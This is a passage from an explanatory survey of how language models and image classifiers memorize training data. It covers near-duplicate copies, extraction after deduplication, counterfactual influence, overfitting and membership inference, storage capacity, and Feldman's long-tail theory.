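| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

A copy with five changed tokens adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens replaced still adds some. Three newer models from Google, Microsoft and Meta gave similar results. Near-duplicates taken from SlimPajama itself added 0.71 times as much as an exact copy at up to 10 edits and 0.67 times as much at 21 to 30 edits, so versions that a 50-token filter leaves behind can add substantially to memorization.

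The researchers call this "mosaic memory", because the model assembles the original from overlapping fragments. When they cut the canary into 20-token pieces and put one random token between neighbouring pieces, a copy was worth 0.83. When they scattered the same pieces separately through the books, it was worth 0.48. The model therefore learns something from isolated fragments, but more when they appear together and in sequence.

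Shared meaning contributed much less to memorization than shared words did. A paraphrase written by GPT-4o counted as 0.34 of an exact copy and one by Llama-3-8B as only 0.13, and paraphrases that reused more of the original's four-token sequences counted for more. A copy with 15 tokens replaced by random ones, which destroys the meaning of the passage, still counted as 0.43. The models tested were fairly small and had only a short extra round of training on the canaries, and Shilov and colleagues note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

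The values in the table measure how easily a canary can be detected, not how often the model copies it word for word. Even with ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B reproduced only 4 of the 100 canaries perfectly from their first half. The researchers therefore also scored partial matches with BLEU, which measures word overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.18 with ten exact copies, 0.11 when nine of the ten had ten tokens replaced, and 0.06 with a single copy. So altered copies make the original easier to extract, though most of the output was still far from it.

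Near-duplicates complicate the older experiments that sorted passages by their number of exact copies. Shilov and colleagues searched the Pile in 2024 and found that almost 30% of much-copied sequences had at least one near-duplicate with at most four of the 100 tokens replaced. 10% of the sequences had more of these near-duplicates than exact copies. A passage with 32 recorded copies may therefore have affected the model as strongly as one with 50 or 60. Near-duplicates probably caused some of the memorization that Carlini and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues attributed to exact copies in their curves. The *Hubble* experiment is much less exposed to this problem because the researchers randomized the copy counts and removed overlapping documents.

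### Texts that models complete after their removal

If near-duplicates can stand in for exact copies, a model should be able to complete a text even when its training data contains no exact copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages and gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document. In 151,598 cases it produced the next 25 tokens word for word. They then deleted every occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and tried the same prompts again.

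The new model still completed 40% of the sequences. The researchers then repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token window that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the sequences.

| Shared run that triggers deletion | Share of training data kept | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
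| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

Models with 304 million to 2.8 billion weights gave similar percentages. The 40% figure is not a rate for ordinary prose, because the test used only the openings of documents, and many of the paper's examples are standard headings, citation formats and notices from websites that generate thousands of similar pages.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the result in a newer model. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments within the same training run. In the replication, the model completed 74.4% of the sequences, though none of them occurred word for word in its training data. This is nearly twice the percentage Liu and colleagues found, but the percentage depends on which sequences the researchers test, so the effect is not necessarily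 twice as strong in this model.

A model can complete a text that is no longer in its training data for several reasons, which have different implications for memorization. The simplest is that near-copies remained. For example, the filter removed every exact copy of a sequence from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, but the data still contained a version without the comma after "prosecutions" and another without the words "speedy and public". Liu and colleagues searched for near-copies of six surviving sequences, two for each of the three weaker filters, and found some for all six. The search took too much computation to run on more sequences, and it accepted passages that differed in up to 19 of 50 tokens, so it shows that near-copies were available but not that each one was responsible.

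A model might also assemble a text from fragments too short for the filter to catch. Liu and colleagues tested fragments and near-copies separately by fine-tuning, or training finished models a little further on new data. They took three recent texts of about 250 tokens that the models could not plausibly have seen, including an extract from a news article, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. Some versions contained pieces of the text surrounded by random tokens. The models mostly failed to reproduce the whole text from pieces of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with pieces of 100. Other versions kept the text in order but replaced tokens at random positions. Even the smallest model, with half a billion weights, reproduced the original word for word after training on versions in which half the tokens were wrong.

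Each damaged version has different wrong tokens, so every correct token still appears in about half of the versions, and the random replacements form no pattern to learn. In this experiment, altered copies of a whole passage were therefore much more effective than loose fragments at producing exact recall. Liu and colleagues point out that this weakens the Goldfish loss when copies differ, which is consistent with Apertus still reproducing famous works. But the fine-tuning experiment used hundreds of damaged versions in quick succession, which few texts would have in ordinary training data.

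Finally, a model can predict some text even when the training data contains no copy of it. With the strictest filter, the model still completed sequences including the alphabet, the ten times table and a run of numbered headings. These completions, like that of the counting sequence discussed earlier, are not memorization.

Templates are harder to classify. Many surviving sequences came from a slide-sharing site where each page gives a presentation's title and then repeats it after the words "Presentation transcript". The model can copy the title from the prompt, but it must have learned the surrounding text from other pages on the site, so it has memorized the template rather than the individual page. If a template has a blank for a private detail that the prompt does not supply, such as a phone number, near-copies of the page will not help the model fill it in.

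Licences and famous quotations are also predictable to almost any language model, but only because copies of them are everywhere. This weakens one of the checks that Liu and colleagues used. They tested whether GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, could complete the same sequences, and took success as a sign that the text followed a general pattern. But GPT-2's training data also came from the web, and very likely included any given clause of the Constitution. The check therefore works well for number sequences that count up, but not for well-known texts. In two further checks, one using a model trained on a separate part of the same web collection and the other using another language model as judge, stricter filters also left a larger proportion of patterns. The first of these checks has the same weakness.

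Judging by the examples, the 40% is mostly near-copies and templates, while much of the last 1% is predictable patterns. Liu and colleagues found no surviving sequence that the model seemed to have composed independently.

### One copy among a hundred

Liu and colleagues' filters remove all copies of a text at once. Counterfactual memorization measures the effect of removing a single sample, which is why the much-copied licence described earlier scored near zero. In the made-up example from the discussion of exact duplicates, each token of the passage has a probability of 0.978 after 100 copies, and random sampling would reproduce all 50 tokens about one time in three. Removing one copy raises the loss per token by about 0.00025 nats, while removing all 100 raises it by about 3 nats.

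Zhang and colleagues wanted their measure to work this way because earlier tests mostly found familiar phrases and boilerplate, whereas they were looking for texts that a model has learned from a single document. Besides the stock-option notices in the news data, low-scoring texts included Wikipedia articles on small communities in Virginia that differ only in the names of the place and the county. Other texts, such as badly formatted pages, scored low because even models trained on them could not predict them well, so a low score does not always mean that a text has copies.

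Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, showed the two measures moving in opposite directions in one experiment. They used 1,000 unique question-and-answer pairs and 100 further questions that each came with five answers: the true one and four versions of it with a single token replaced. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B on random halves of this data. That allowed them to compute the influence of any sample i on the model's prediction of any sample t:

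influence of i on t = E[loss on t | trained without i] − E[loss on t | trained with i]

When i and t are the same sample, this is counterfactual memorization, measured by loss. It averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for records with near-duplicates. Yet when given the questions, the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates far more accurately, with an average BLEU score of 0.36 against 0.07 for unique answers. This is as expected, since a model could train on up to five versions of the answers with near-duplicates. Ranking the records by counterfactual memorization would therefore have made the records that were easier to extract look safer.

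For a unique record, the most influential sample had on average nine times as much influence on the prediction for that record as the second most influential. For a record with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3, because the altered versions had nearly as much influence as the record itself. The same comparison can find near-duplicates that nobody planted. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and looked for pictures whose two most influential samples had similar influence. In the clearest case, a picture's influence on its own prediction was 0.6680 and that of a near-duplicate was 0.6681.

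To measure how much a text, in all its versions, contributes to what a model memorizes, researchers must leave every version out of the training data, so they first have to decide what counts as a version. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model could still complete 40% of the texts when the filter removed only exact copies, 8% when it also removed passages sharing 20 tokens, and about 1% under the strictest filter. Some of the total drop came from losing other training data, since the strictest filter removed nearly a third of it. But most of the drop came in the step from 40% to 8%, which removed less than 1% of the data.

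## Overfitting and memorization early in training

The oldest explanation of memorization is overfitting. A network with more weights than training samples can fit every sample separately, errors included, and a network that has done so predicts new data badly. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) call this the traditional view in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. On this view, a model that does as well on unseen data as on its training data must have learned patterns rather than samples, so a developer who stops training before the model overfits has little reason to worry about memorization.

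If overfitting is meant in the wider sense, as the gap between the training loss and the loss on unseen data, this view predicts that a model without a gap should not reveal its training samples. A large gap does expose training samples, but a small one proves very little. In the narrower sense, overfitting is the stage at which the loss on unseen data rises, and the view predicts that memorization should be slight before that stage and grow during it, which experiments contradict.

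### How a gap gives samples away

The best support for the older view is a short proof by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). They used the coin-flip game for membership inference and scored each attacker by its advantage, which is the share of training samples it calls members minus the share of fresh samples it calls members. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1.

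Suppose that the loss on a sample never exceeds some number B. The attacker looks up the model's loss on the sample and answers "not a member" with probability loss/B. On fresh samples it gives this answer at a rate equal to their average loss divided by B, and on training samples at a rate equal to their average loss divided by B. The difference between the two rates is the advantage:

advantage = (average loss on unseen data − average loss on training data) / B

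When a classifier's loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, B is 1 and the attacker's advantage equals the gap between the classifier's accuracy on training data and on new data. If a model labels all its training images correctly and 92% of new ones, the advantage is 0.08, so the attacker guesses right 54% of the time.

Overfitting is therefore sufficient for membership inference, but the formula guarantees only a weak attack and does not apply to extraction. The formula also fits language models poorly because their loss has no upper limit. The attacker has to cap the loss, and a high cap makes the guaranteed advantage small.

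Yeom and colleagues also proved, with a counterexample, that membership inference does not require overfitting. They altered the training program so that for each training image it adds a scrambled image with a random-looking label, computing both from the original with a secret key. An attacker who has the key scrambles a suspect image and checks whether the model gives the matching label. With ten classes and three keys, an image from outside the training set passes all three checks by chance about once in a thousand times, so the attacker's advantage is about 0.999. On ordinary images the model behaves almost as it would without the added images, and the gap between its training and test performance hardly changes. The researchers trained image classifiers this way and could recover membership with little loss of accuracy.

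This settles the logical point, but it relies on deliberately adding scrambled images to the training data, which an ordinary training program doesn't do. The model has also plainly overfitted those images, and the gap looks small only because nobody measures it on them.

### What the average hides

The gap is closely related to counterfactual memorization. Suppose we replace one training sample with a fresh one and train again. The new model was not trained on the sample we removed, so its expected loss on that sample is the average loss on unseen data. The gap therefore equals the average amount by which training on a sample lowers the model's loss on that sample. Yeom and colleagues cite this as a known theorem about the stability of learning algorithms.

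Overfitting in the wider sense is thus the average of memorization, which it is supposed to explain. A model can memorize some samples with a gap of exactly zero only if training on others makes it worse at predicting those others. Researchers who report memorization without overfitting usually mean only that the gap was too small to notice or that the loss on unseen data was still falling.

A gap can easily be too small to notice. Take an invented training set of 100,000 documents, in which the model would have a loss of 3 nats per token on every document if it had not trained on it:

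| Documents | Number | Loss without training on them | Loss after training on them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,990 | 3.000 | 2.998 | 0.002 |
| Closely fitted | 10 | 3.000 | 0.100 | 2.900 |
| All | 100,000 | 3.000 | 2.998 | 0.0023 |

The ten closely fitted documents raise the average gap from 0.0020 to 0.0023 nats. If losses vary between real documents with a standard deviation of 0.5, a validation set of 10,000 documents estimates the average loss with a standard error of about 0.005 nats, which is about twice the gap. The developer would see 3.00 for both training and validation loss.

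With the loss capped at 10 nats, the attack of Yeom and colleagues would have an advantage of 0.0002 on this model. But an attacker who labels a document a member only when its loss is below 1 would find all ten with no false positives. Random sampling would reproduce a 50-token passage from one of the ten about once in 150 attempts, compared with about once in 10⁶⁵ for an ordinary document. Real documents vary in how hard they are to predict, so a single threshold works less well on them than the likelihood-ratio attack.

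Memorization of copied text can also go undetected in the average gap between training and validation loss. A software licence that occurs in thousands of training files will occur in the validation files too, unless someone has removed it. The model then predicts it equally well in both, so it adds nothing to the gap even though anyone can extract it from the model.

### Canaries and the turning point

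Carlini and colleagues tested the prediction about timing with their small language model, a recurrent network with about 600,000 weights. They placed a nine-digit canary near the start of the training data, kept the order fixed and measured exposure after every batch. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the batch with the canary, then drifted, often downwards, until the next epoch. It was 3 bits after one epoch and 8 bits after three. An exposure of 3 bits is weak evidence of memorization, since a number absent from the data would reach it one time in eight, but such a number would reach 8 bits only one time in 256.

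A second run used only 5% of the original training data, about 250 kilobytes, so that the model would overfit quickly. The test loss fell for ten epochs and then rose. Exposure climbed steeply during those ten epochs, and by the end of them the canary ranked first among the billion candidates. Exposure then stopped rising. At epoch 40, after 30 epochs of worsening test loss, estimated exposure was slightly lower than at epoch 10.

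The older view predicts the opposite for the narrower sense of overfitting. The model memorized the canary while it was still getting better at predicting other text, and the overfitting stage added no further memorization. The result doesn't show that the gap was zero at epoch 10, because a gap can open long before the test loss starts to rise. "Early" here means by epoch 10, when the model had already trained on the canary ten times.

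If overfitting caused the memorization, remedies for overfitting should reduce memorization too. Carlini and colleagues tried weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On the small dataset, weight decay lowered the validation loss but left exposure unchanged. Dropout, tested on ten models per rate, had no statistically significant effect on exposure at any rate that preserved accuracy.

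Differentially private training did reduce memorization. It shortens any sample's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise, which limits how far one sample can move the weights. An ordinary model trained on the full dataset had a test loss of 1.17 and an exposure of 31 bits. With clipping and far too little noise for any useful formal guarantee, the test loss was slightly worse, at 1.26, but the exposure was only 2.8 bits. The limit on the influence of single samples protected the canary.

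### Larger models before they overfit

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) measured how much language models of different sizes memorize before they begin to overfit. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights for many epochs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens. They counted a training token as memorized if the model ranked it first given the text before it, and they defined the start of overfitting as the first epoch in which validation loss rose. Larger models generally memorized a larger share of the training tokens before that epoch and needed fewer epochs to memorize 90% of them, even when the researchers held the learning rate constant.

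The measure of memorization is the weak point. In the survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that it is simply accuracy on the training data and cannot identify memorization. A model that ranks "of" first after "the United States" may have learned this from thousands of other documents. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so their accuracy before overfitting would be higher even if they had memorized nothing. Subtracting accuracy on comparable unseen text would have answered the objection, but the main comparison does not do this. The high accuracy the models reached later is more convincing evidence of memorization, because no language model correctly predicts 90% of the tokens in unfamiliar Wikipedia articles.

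Another experiment by Tirumala and colleagues is less open to the objection. They put a unique document number in front of every training passage and found that a model with 125 million weights then reached high training accuracy sooner. Adding the numbers to the vocabulary without using them also helped, but less. Since a unique number cannot help a model predict text in general, it can only serve as a label under which the model stores one passage. Names and numerals may also serve as labels in ordinary text, since the models learned nouns and numerals faster than verbs and adjectives. The experiment shows that the models stored individual passages, but not how much they stored before overfitting.

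### How much a model can store

"Early overfitting" can mean that a model fits one sample too closely while still improving overall, as happened with the canary. It can also mean that a network first stores samples one by one and learns general patterns only when it runs out of room. This much broader claim requires a limit on storage, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured one in *How much do language models memorize?*.

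Their method treats memorization as compression. A text to which a model gives probability p can be encoded in −log₂ p bits, so the better a model predicts a text, the shorter the code. To separate memorization from general knowledge of the language, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge:

memorization of x = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

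If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 210, it has memorized none.

To find the limit, the researchers used data with no patterns that a model could generalize. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each sequence 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. They trained small GPT-style models on increasingly large sets of these sequences and added up the bits that each model had memorized. The total rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

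The amount stored by one model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight, which is enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. When trained on 72,000 sequences, the same model still stores about 25 million bits, or half of each sequence on average. Across all the models, the mean was 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the size of each weight added only 9% to the capacity. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

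The researchers then repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated passages of web text. On small datasets the models memorized nearly everything, and 32 tokens of a training passage were enough to extract the rest. As the dataset approached the model's capacity, the loss on unseen text rose. Once the data exceeded capacity, that loss fell quickly and the models memorized less of each passage. This rise and fall is called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model can no longer store passages separately, it has to reuse the same information for many of them, and that this reuse is generalization. On the largest datasets, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones.

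Membership inference weakened in the same way. A model with 1.56 billion weights has a capacity of about 5.6 billion bits. When it trained on 18.9 million samples, it had roughly 300 bits of capacity per sample, and a simple loss-based attack scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. With 171 million samples, or 33 bits per sample, the same attack scored 0.55.

Large language models train on far more data than they can store. If 3.6 bits per weight holds for a model with 8 billion weights, it can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens when spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens. But a model need not spread its capacity evenly. A random seven-digit phone number takes 23 bits, so 29 billion bits would have room for more than a billion of them. The capacity limit applies to the total, and the results on membership inference concern the average sample, so neither rules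 out close fitting of a few samples. For example, the network of Carlini and colleagues stored the canary's 30 bits, although at a similar rate it could hold only about 270 kilobytes and its training text took up 1.7 megabytes even after compression.

### Patterns before noise

Morris and colleagues write that models memorize until their capacity fills and then begin to generalize. Their main evidence compares separate models trained on datasets of different sizes, rather than following one model through training. Each model trained for a million steps of 2,048 samples, so a model with a dataset of 100,000 passages went through it about 20,000 times. After that many repetitions, a model will have stored whatever it has room for, and researchers cannot tell from its final state whether it learned patterns or samples first.

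Arpit and colleagues examined the order in which networks learn and memorize within a single training run. They took two standard datasets of small images, replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones, and tracked accuracy on correctly labelled validation images. A network can fit a random label only by memorizing it. Validation accuracy peaked while training accuracy was still low, then declined as the networks fitted the random labels. The networks had learned what real images of each class have in common before they memorized the random labels. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, found the same order in a simplified problem, where a classifier first learned the pattern that fitted 90% of the training data and then memorized the other 10%. In image generators, too, copying comes late in training.

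A simpler experiment by Arpit and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a network on real images for one epoch from each of 100 random initializations and counted how often it misclassified each image. It classified many images correctly almost every time or incorrectly almost every time, which suggests that some images fit the patterns networks learn early and others don't. When the images were pure noise, error rates differed between images no more than chance would produce. If networks simply stored real images one by one, the results for real images should have been closer to those for noise.

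So there is little evidence that networks generally begin training by storing samples. But memorization doesn't always come after learning general patterns, since the canary's exposure rose during the same epochs in which the model learned to predict ordinary text. How early a sample is memorized probably depends on whether it conflicts with the rest of the data. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" conflicts with every correctly labelled cat, so the network can fit it only by learning an exception. Nine digits after "The random number is", however, contradict nothing else in the data. No general pattern predicts them, so their loss stays high and each presentation produces a large gradient towards those digits.

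Competition may also explain why results on dropout differ. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout was the most effective of several methods at slowing the memorization of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. But dropout did not reduce memorization of the canary. Arpit's networks had to memorize tens of thousands of random labels, which uses much of a network's capacity, while a single canary uses almost none.

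### When a small subset is repeated

Overfitting one part of the data can also make a model perform worse on other text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main series, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once, and 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. They varied the size of the subset, which changed the number of repetitions, and measured the loss on unseen text.

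The damage was greatest between two extremes, repeating a large subset a few times and repeating a tiny one very many times, both of which did little harm. For a model with 800 million weights, the worst case was repeating 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, 100 times. The model then predicted unseen text about as badly as a normally trained model less than half its size, even though nine tenths of its training was unchanged.

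Hernandez and colleagues explain with some rough arithmetic why training would lead to such a bad result. A model with 800 million weights has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token and one with 400 million about 2.2, while memorized text has a loss of 0. Suppose that memorizing the subset costs the model the equivalent of half its weights. Its average training loss is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

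This training loss is slightly less than the 2.0 the model would have without memorizing anything. Gradient descent lowers the training loss, so it can favour memorization even though the model gets worse at everything else. On these numbers, memorization no longer lowers the training loss when the repeated share falls below 9%. That fits their finding that when repeated text made up only 3% of training, the worst damage was equivalent to losing about 15% of the weights.

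The arithmetic shows that the exchange would be worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why memorizing the subset should do so much damage. The researchers suspect that it uses up a large fraction of the model's capacity. Later measurements by Morris and colleagues make this explanation doubtful, at least in its simplest form. At 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token, the subset contains about 290 million bits, and a model with 800 million weights can hold about 2.9 billion, so the subset should fit into a tenth of the model. A hundred presentations may be too few for the model to store text that efficiently, or the damage may come from something other than lack of capacity.

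There is some evidence that repeated data also damages a model's ability to copy from its prompt. Hernandez and colleagues gave their models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row, which a model can predict easily by copying from the earlier repetitions. Training with 3% repeated data reduced performance on this test to that of a model a third of the size. The researchers also found damage to induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Late in a paragraph that had already mentioned the Potters, a very small model trained with 10% repeated data gave the ending "ters" a probability below 4% after "Pot", while a normally trained one gave it more than 97%.

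In runs where 90% of the tokens were repeated, the loss on unseen text fell, rose in the middle of training and fell again. The rise coincided with the loss on the repeated subset approaching zero. Memorizing that subset seems to have caused the rise, which is how we recognize overfitting. In the older view, overfitting causes memorization.

### What early checkpoints predict

If models memorize some samples early, a developer might hope to test a partly trained model and stop the run if it has memorized something private. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tried this with Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same data in the same order. They gave each checkpoint the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if greedy decoding produced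 the next 32 exactly. They used only the first 23 million of the 146 million training sequences, because every checkpoint they tested had already seen those.

The results for the largest model consist of precision and recall. Precision is the share of sequences memorized at a checkpoint that the finished model also memorized. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorized sequences that the checkpoint had already memorized.

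| Sequences seen | Share of training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Precision is high because early memorization mostly lasts. More than nine in ten of the sequences the model could reproduce after a sixth of its training were still reproducible at the end. But recall is low because half of the sequences memorized by the end became extractable only later, although the model had already trained on all of them. An earlier draft of the paper gave much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code, since corrected.

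Later training could make an earlier text extractable by repeating it, and some of these sequences probably had copies or near-copies further on in the data. Later training could also make the model better at predicting text in general, so that it fills in the few tokens it previously got wrong, since a single wrong token is enough to fail the test. In that case the sequence may have left a trace in the model from the start, and researchers found in 2026 that memorized sequences can be told apart from others within the first 1% of training. The experiment by Biderman and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not consider what the sequences contained.

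Smaller models were no better than early checkpoints for predicting what a large model would memorize. The fully trained model with 70 million weights had memorized only 20% of the sequences that the model with 12 billion weights memorized, and the one with 1.4 billion had memorized 55%. Even the model with 6.9 billion weights, which takes more than half as much compute to train, had not memorized a fifth of them. A developer who finds that an early checkpoint has memorized a phone number can be fairly sure that the final model will have it too, but not finding it is only weak evidence that the final model won't.

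## Why learning from rare examples can require memorizing them

Models can memorize samples while their predictions on new data are still improving, so memorizing may be part of what improves them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that on some kinds of data no learner can come close to the best possible accuracy without it. His argument, the long-tail theory, is about classifiers, which give each sample a label such as "bird" or "truck". It has four premises:

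1. The data fall into many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, show different species, poses and backgrounds, and the learner does not know in advance how common each combination is.
2. The frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail. A few are common, and a great many rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data.
3. The learner cannot reliably label a subpopulation until it has seen a member of it.
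4. A single member does not reveal how common its subpopulation is.

If a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the data, a training set of n samples will typically contain about one member of it, and a test set of the same size will contain about one more. Learning the label of that single training sample therefore improves test accuracy. Other single samples are outliers, from subpopulations so rare that nothing like them will appear again, so learning their labels doesn't help. Since the learner cannot tell the two cases apart, its most accurate strategy is to fit both.

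Here, a model fits a sample if it predicts the label recorded for that sample in the training data. If the model can't infer that label from the other samples, it has to memorize the sample to fit it. Feldman measures memorization as how much more likely a model is to predict the recorded label when it is trained with the sample than without it.

### The cost of ignoring single samples

Call a sample a singleton if it is the only one from its subpopulation in the training set. Feldman's main result, in its simplest form, is

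error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

The error is the share of new samples that the model mislabels, averaged over the possible training sets and subpopulation frequencies. The lowest achievable error is that of the best learner with the same training data, which is usually well above zero because some subpopulations are missing from the data altogether. The remaining term is

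τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that exactly one of n samples comes from it is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁ is an average of the frequencies, weighted by the chance of seeing each subpopulation exactly once. In other words, it is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that the learner has seen once, and therefore the probability that the next sample comes from it. Every singleton that the model gets wrong adds τ₁ to its error.

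Feldman calculated this for 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations under Zipf's law, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then singletons, and τ₁ is 0.47/n. Getting all the singletons wrong would add 0.17n × 0.47/n, or 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gets a tenth of the singletons right, so the added error is about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable 15%.

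The result can still hold when some recorded labels are wrong. The extra error from not fitting a singleton is proportional to the margin by which its recorded label is more likely than any other. If a tenth of the labels were random, the margin would still be about 0.9, and the learner should fit its singletons, including the mislabelled ones. It should not fit a mislabelled sample from a common subpopulation, because the other samples from that subpopulation show the right label.

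Feldman's theory also assumes that a model's prediction on a training sample tends to carry over to the rest of the subpopulation. The theory needs this assumption because no new photograph matches a training photograph pixel for pixel, so one could alter any classifier to give wrong answers on exactly its training images without changing its accuracy on new ones. Feldman multiplies the extra error from not fitting rare samples by the strength of this link. He proved that the link is strong for certain linear classifiers on high-dimensional data. For deep networks, he argued only that they resemble such classifiers and methods that look up the nearest training sample.

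### A long tail and a short one

In a made-up problem with 1,000 training samples and two classes, a coin flip decides the label of each subpopulation. The long-tailed dataset below is based on an example of Feldman's.

| | Long tail | Common kinds and outliers | Short tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulations | 500 with frequency 1/1,000 and 500,000 with frequency 1/1,000,000 | 25 with frequency 1/50 and 500,000 with frequency 1/1,000,000 | 50 with frequency 1/50 |
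| Expected singletons | 684 | 500 | 0 |
| τ₁ | 0.00027 | 0.000001 | No singletons |
| Lowest achievable error | 34.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Added error from guessing on singletons | 9.2 points | 0.025 points | None |

In the long-tailed dataset, about 184 of the 684 singletons come from subpopulations that are likely to appear again, and the other 500 are outliers. A learner that could distinguish the two groups could ignore the outliers and lose 0.025 points of accuracy. Without a way to distinguish them, it has to fit all 684 or lose accuracy.

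The middle dataset has nearly as many singletons, but ignoring them barely increases the error. Memorization is therefore necessary only when a substantial share of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n.

Limiting memorization also lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman considered a learner for which training on a sample can raise the chance of predicting that sample's recorded label by at most 50 percentage points. For a group with ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, this learner loses 1.5 points of accuracy if the group has 50,000 samples and 3.5 points if it has 10,000. This would explain why differentially private training, which limits the influence of each sample, lowers accuracy most for small groups.

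### Removing the memorized images

If each training run left out only one sample, measuring the memorization of every sample in a set of 50,000 to within 0.1 would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each model on a random subset, as in the counterfactual experiments described earlier. Each subset contained 70% of the data. They trained 4,000 models on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

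On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the model's chance of predicting its recorded label by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has thousands of them.

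The difference of 0.8 points on ImageNet is modest, but the memorized images included many outliers and mislabelled pictures, so removing them might have been expected to improve the model. Removing an image also removes whatever the model could have learned from it without memorizing its label. The experiment therefore shows that memorized images are useful, but not that a model has to memorize them.

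If a memorized sample represents a rare subpopulation, it should help the model with a few similar test samples and hardly affect the others. Feldman and Zhang also tested this prediction, by looking for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class where training on the memorized image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 35 such pairs on MNIST, 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these were paired with only one training image.

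When they removed the training images in these pairs from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. A large fall was expected, because they had chosen pairs in which the training image strongly influenced accuracy on the test image. But this fall also accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%, so the removed images had helped little with the other test images.

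Some of this benefit arises only because of how people collected the images. Pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were unrelated photographs of similar things. Networks of different designs also memorized much the same images, which suggests that the cause lies largely in the data.

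*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the removal test on language tasks and also found that removing the most memorized samples hurt performance more than removing random ones. The study estimated memorization with influence functions, which predict the effect of removing a sample without retraining the model. Usynin and colleagues warn that in deep networks these estimates often agree poorly with the actual effect, so this evidence is weaker than the results from the thousands of retrained image models.

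### Storing details that do not matter

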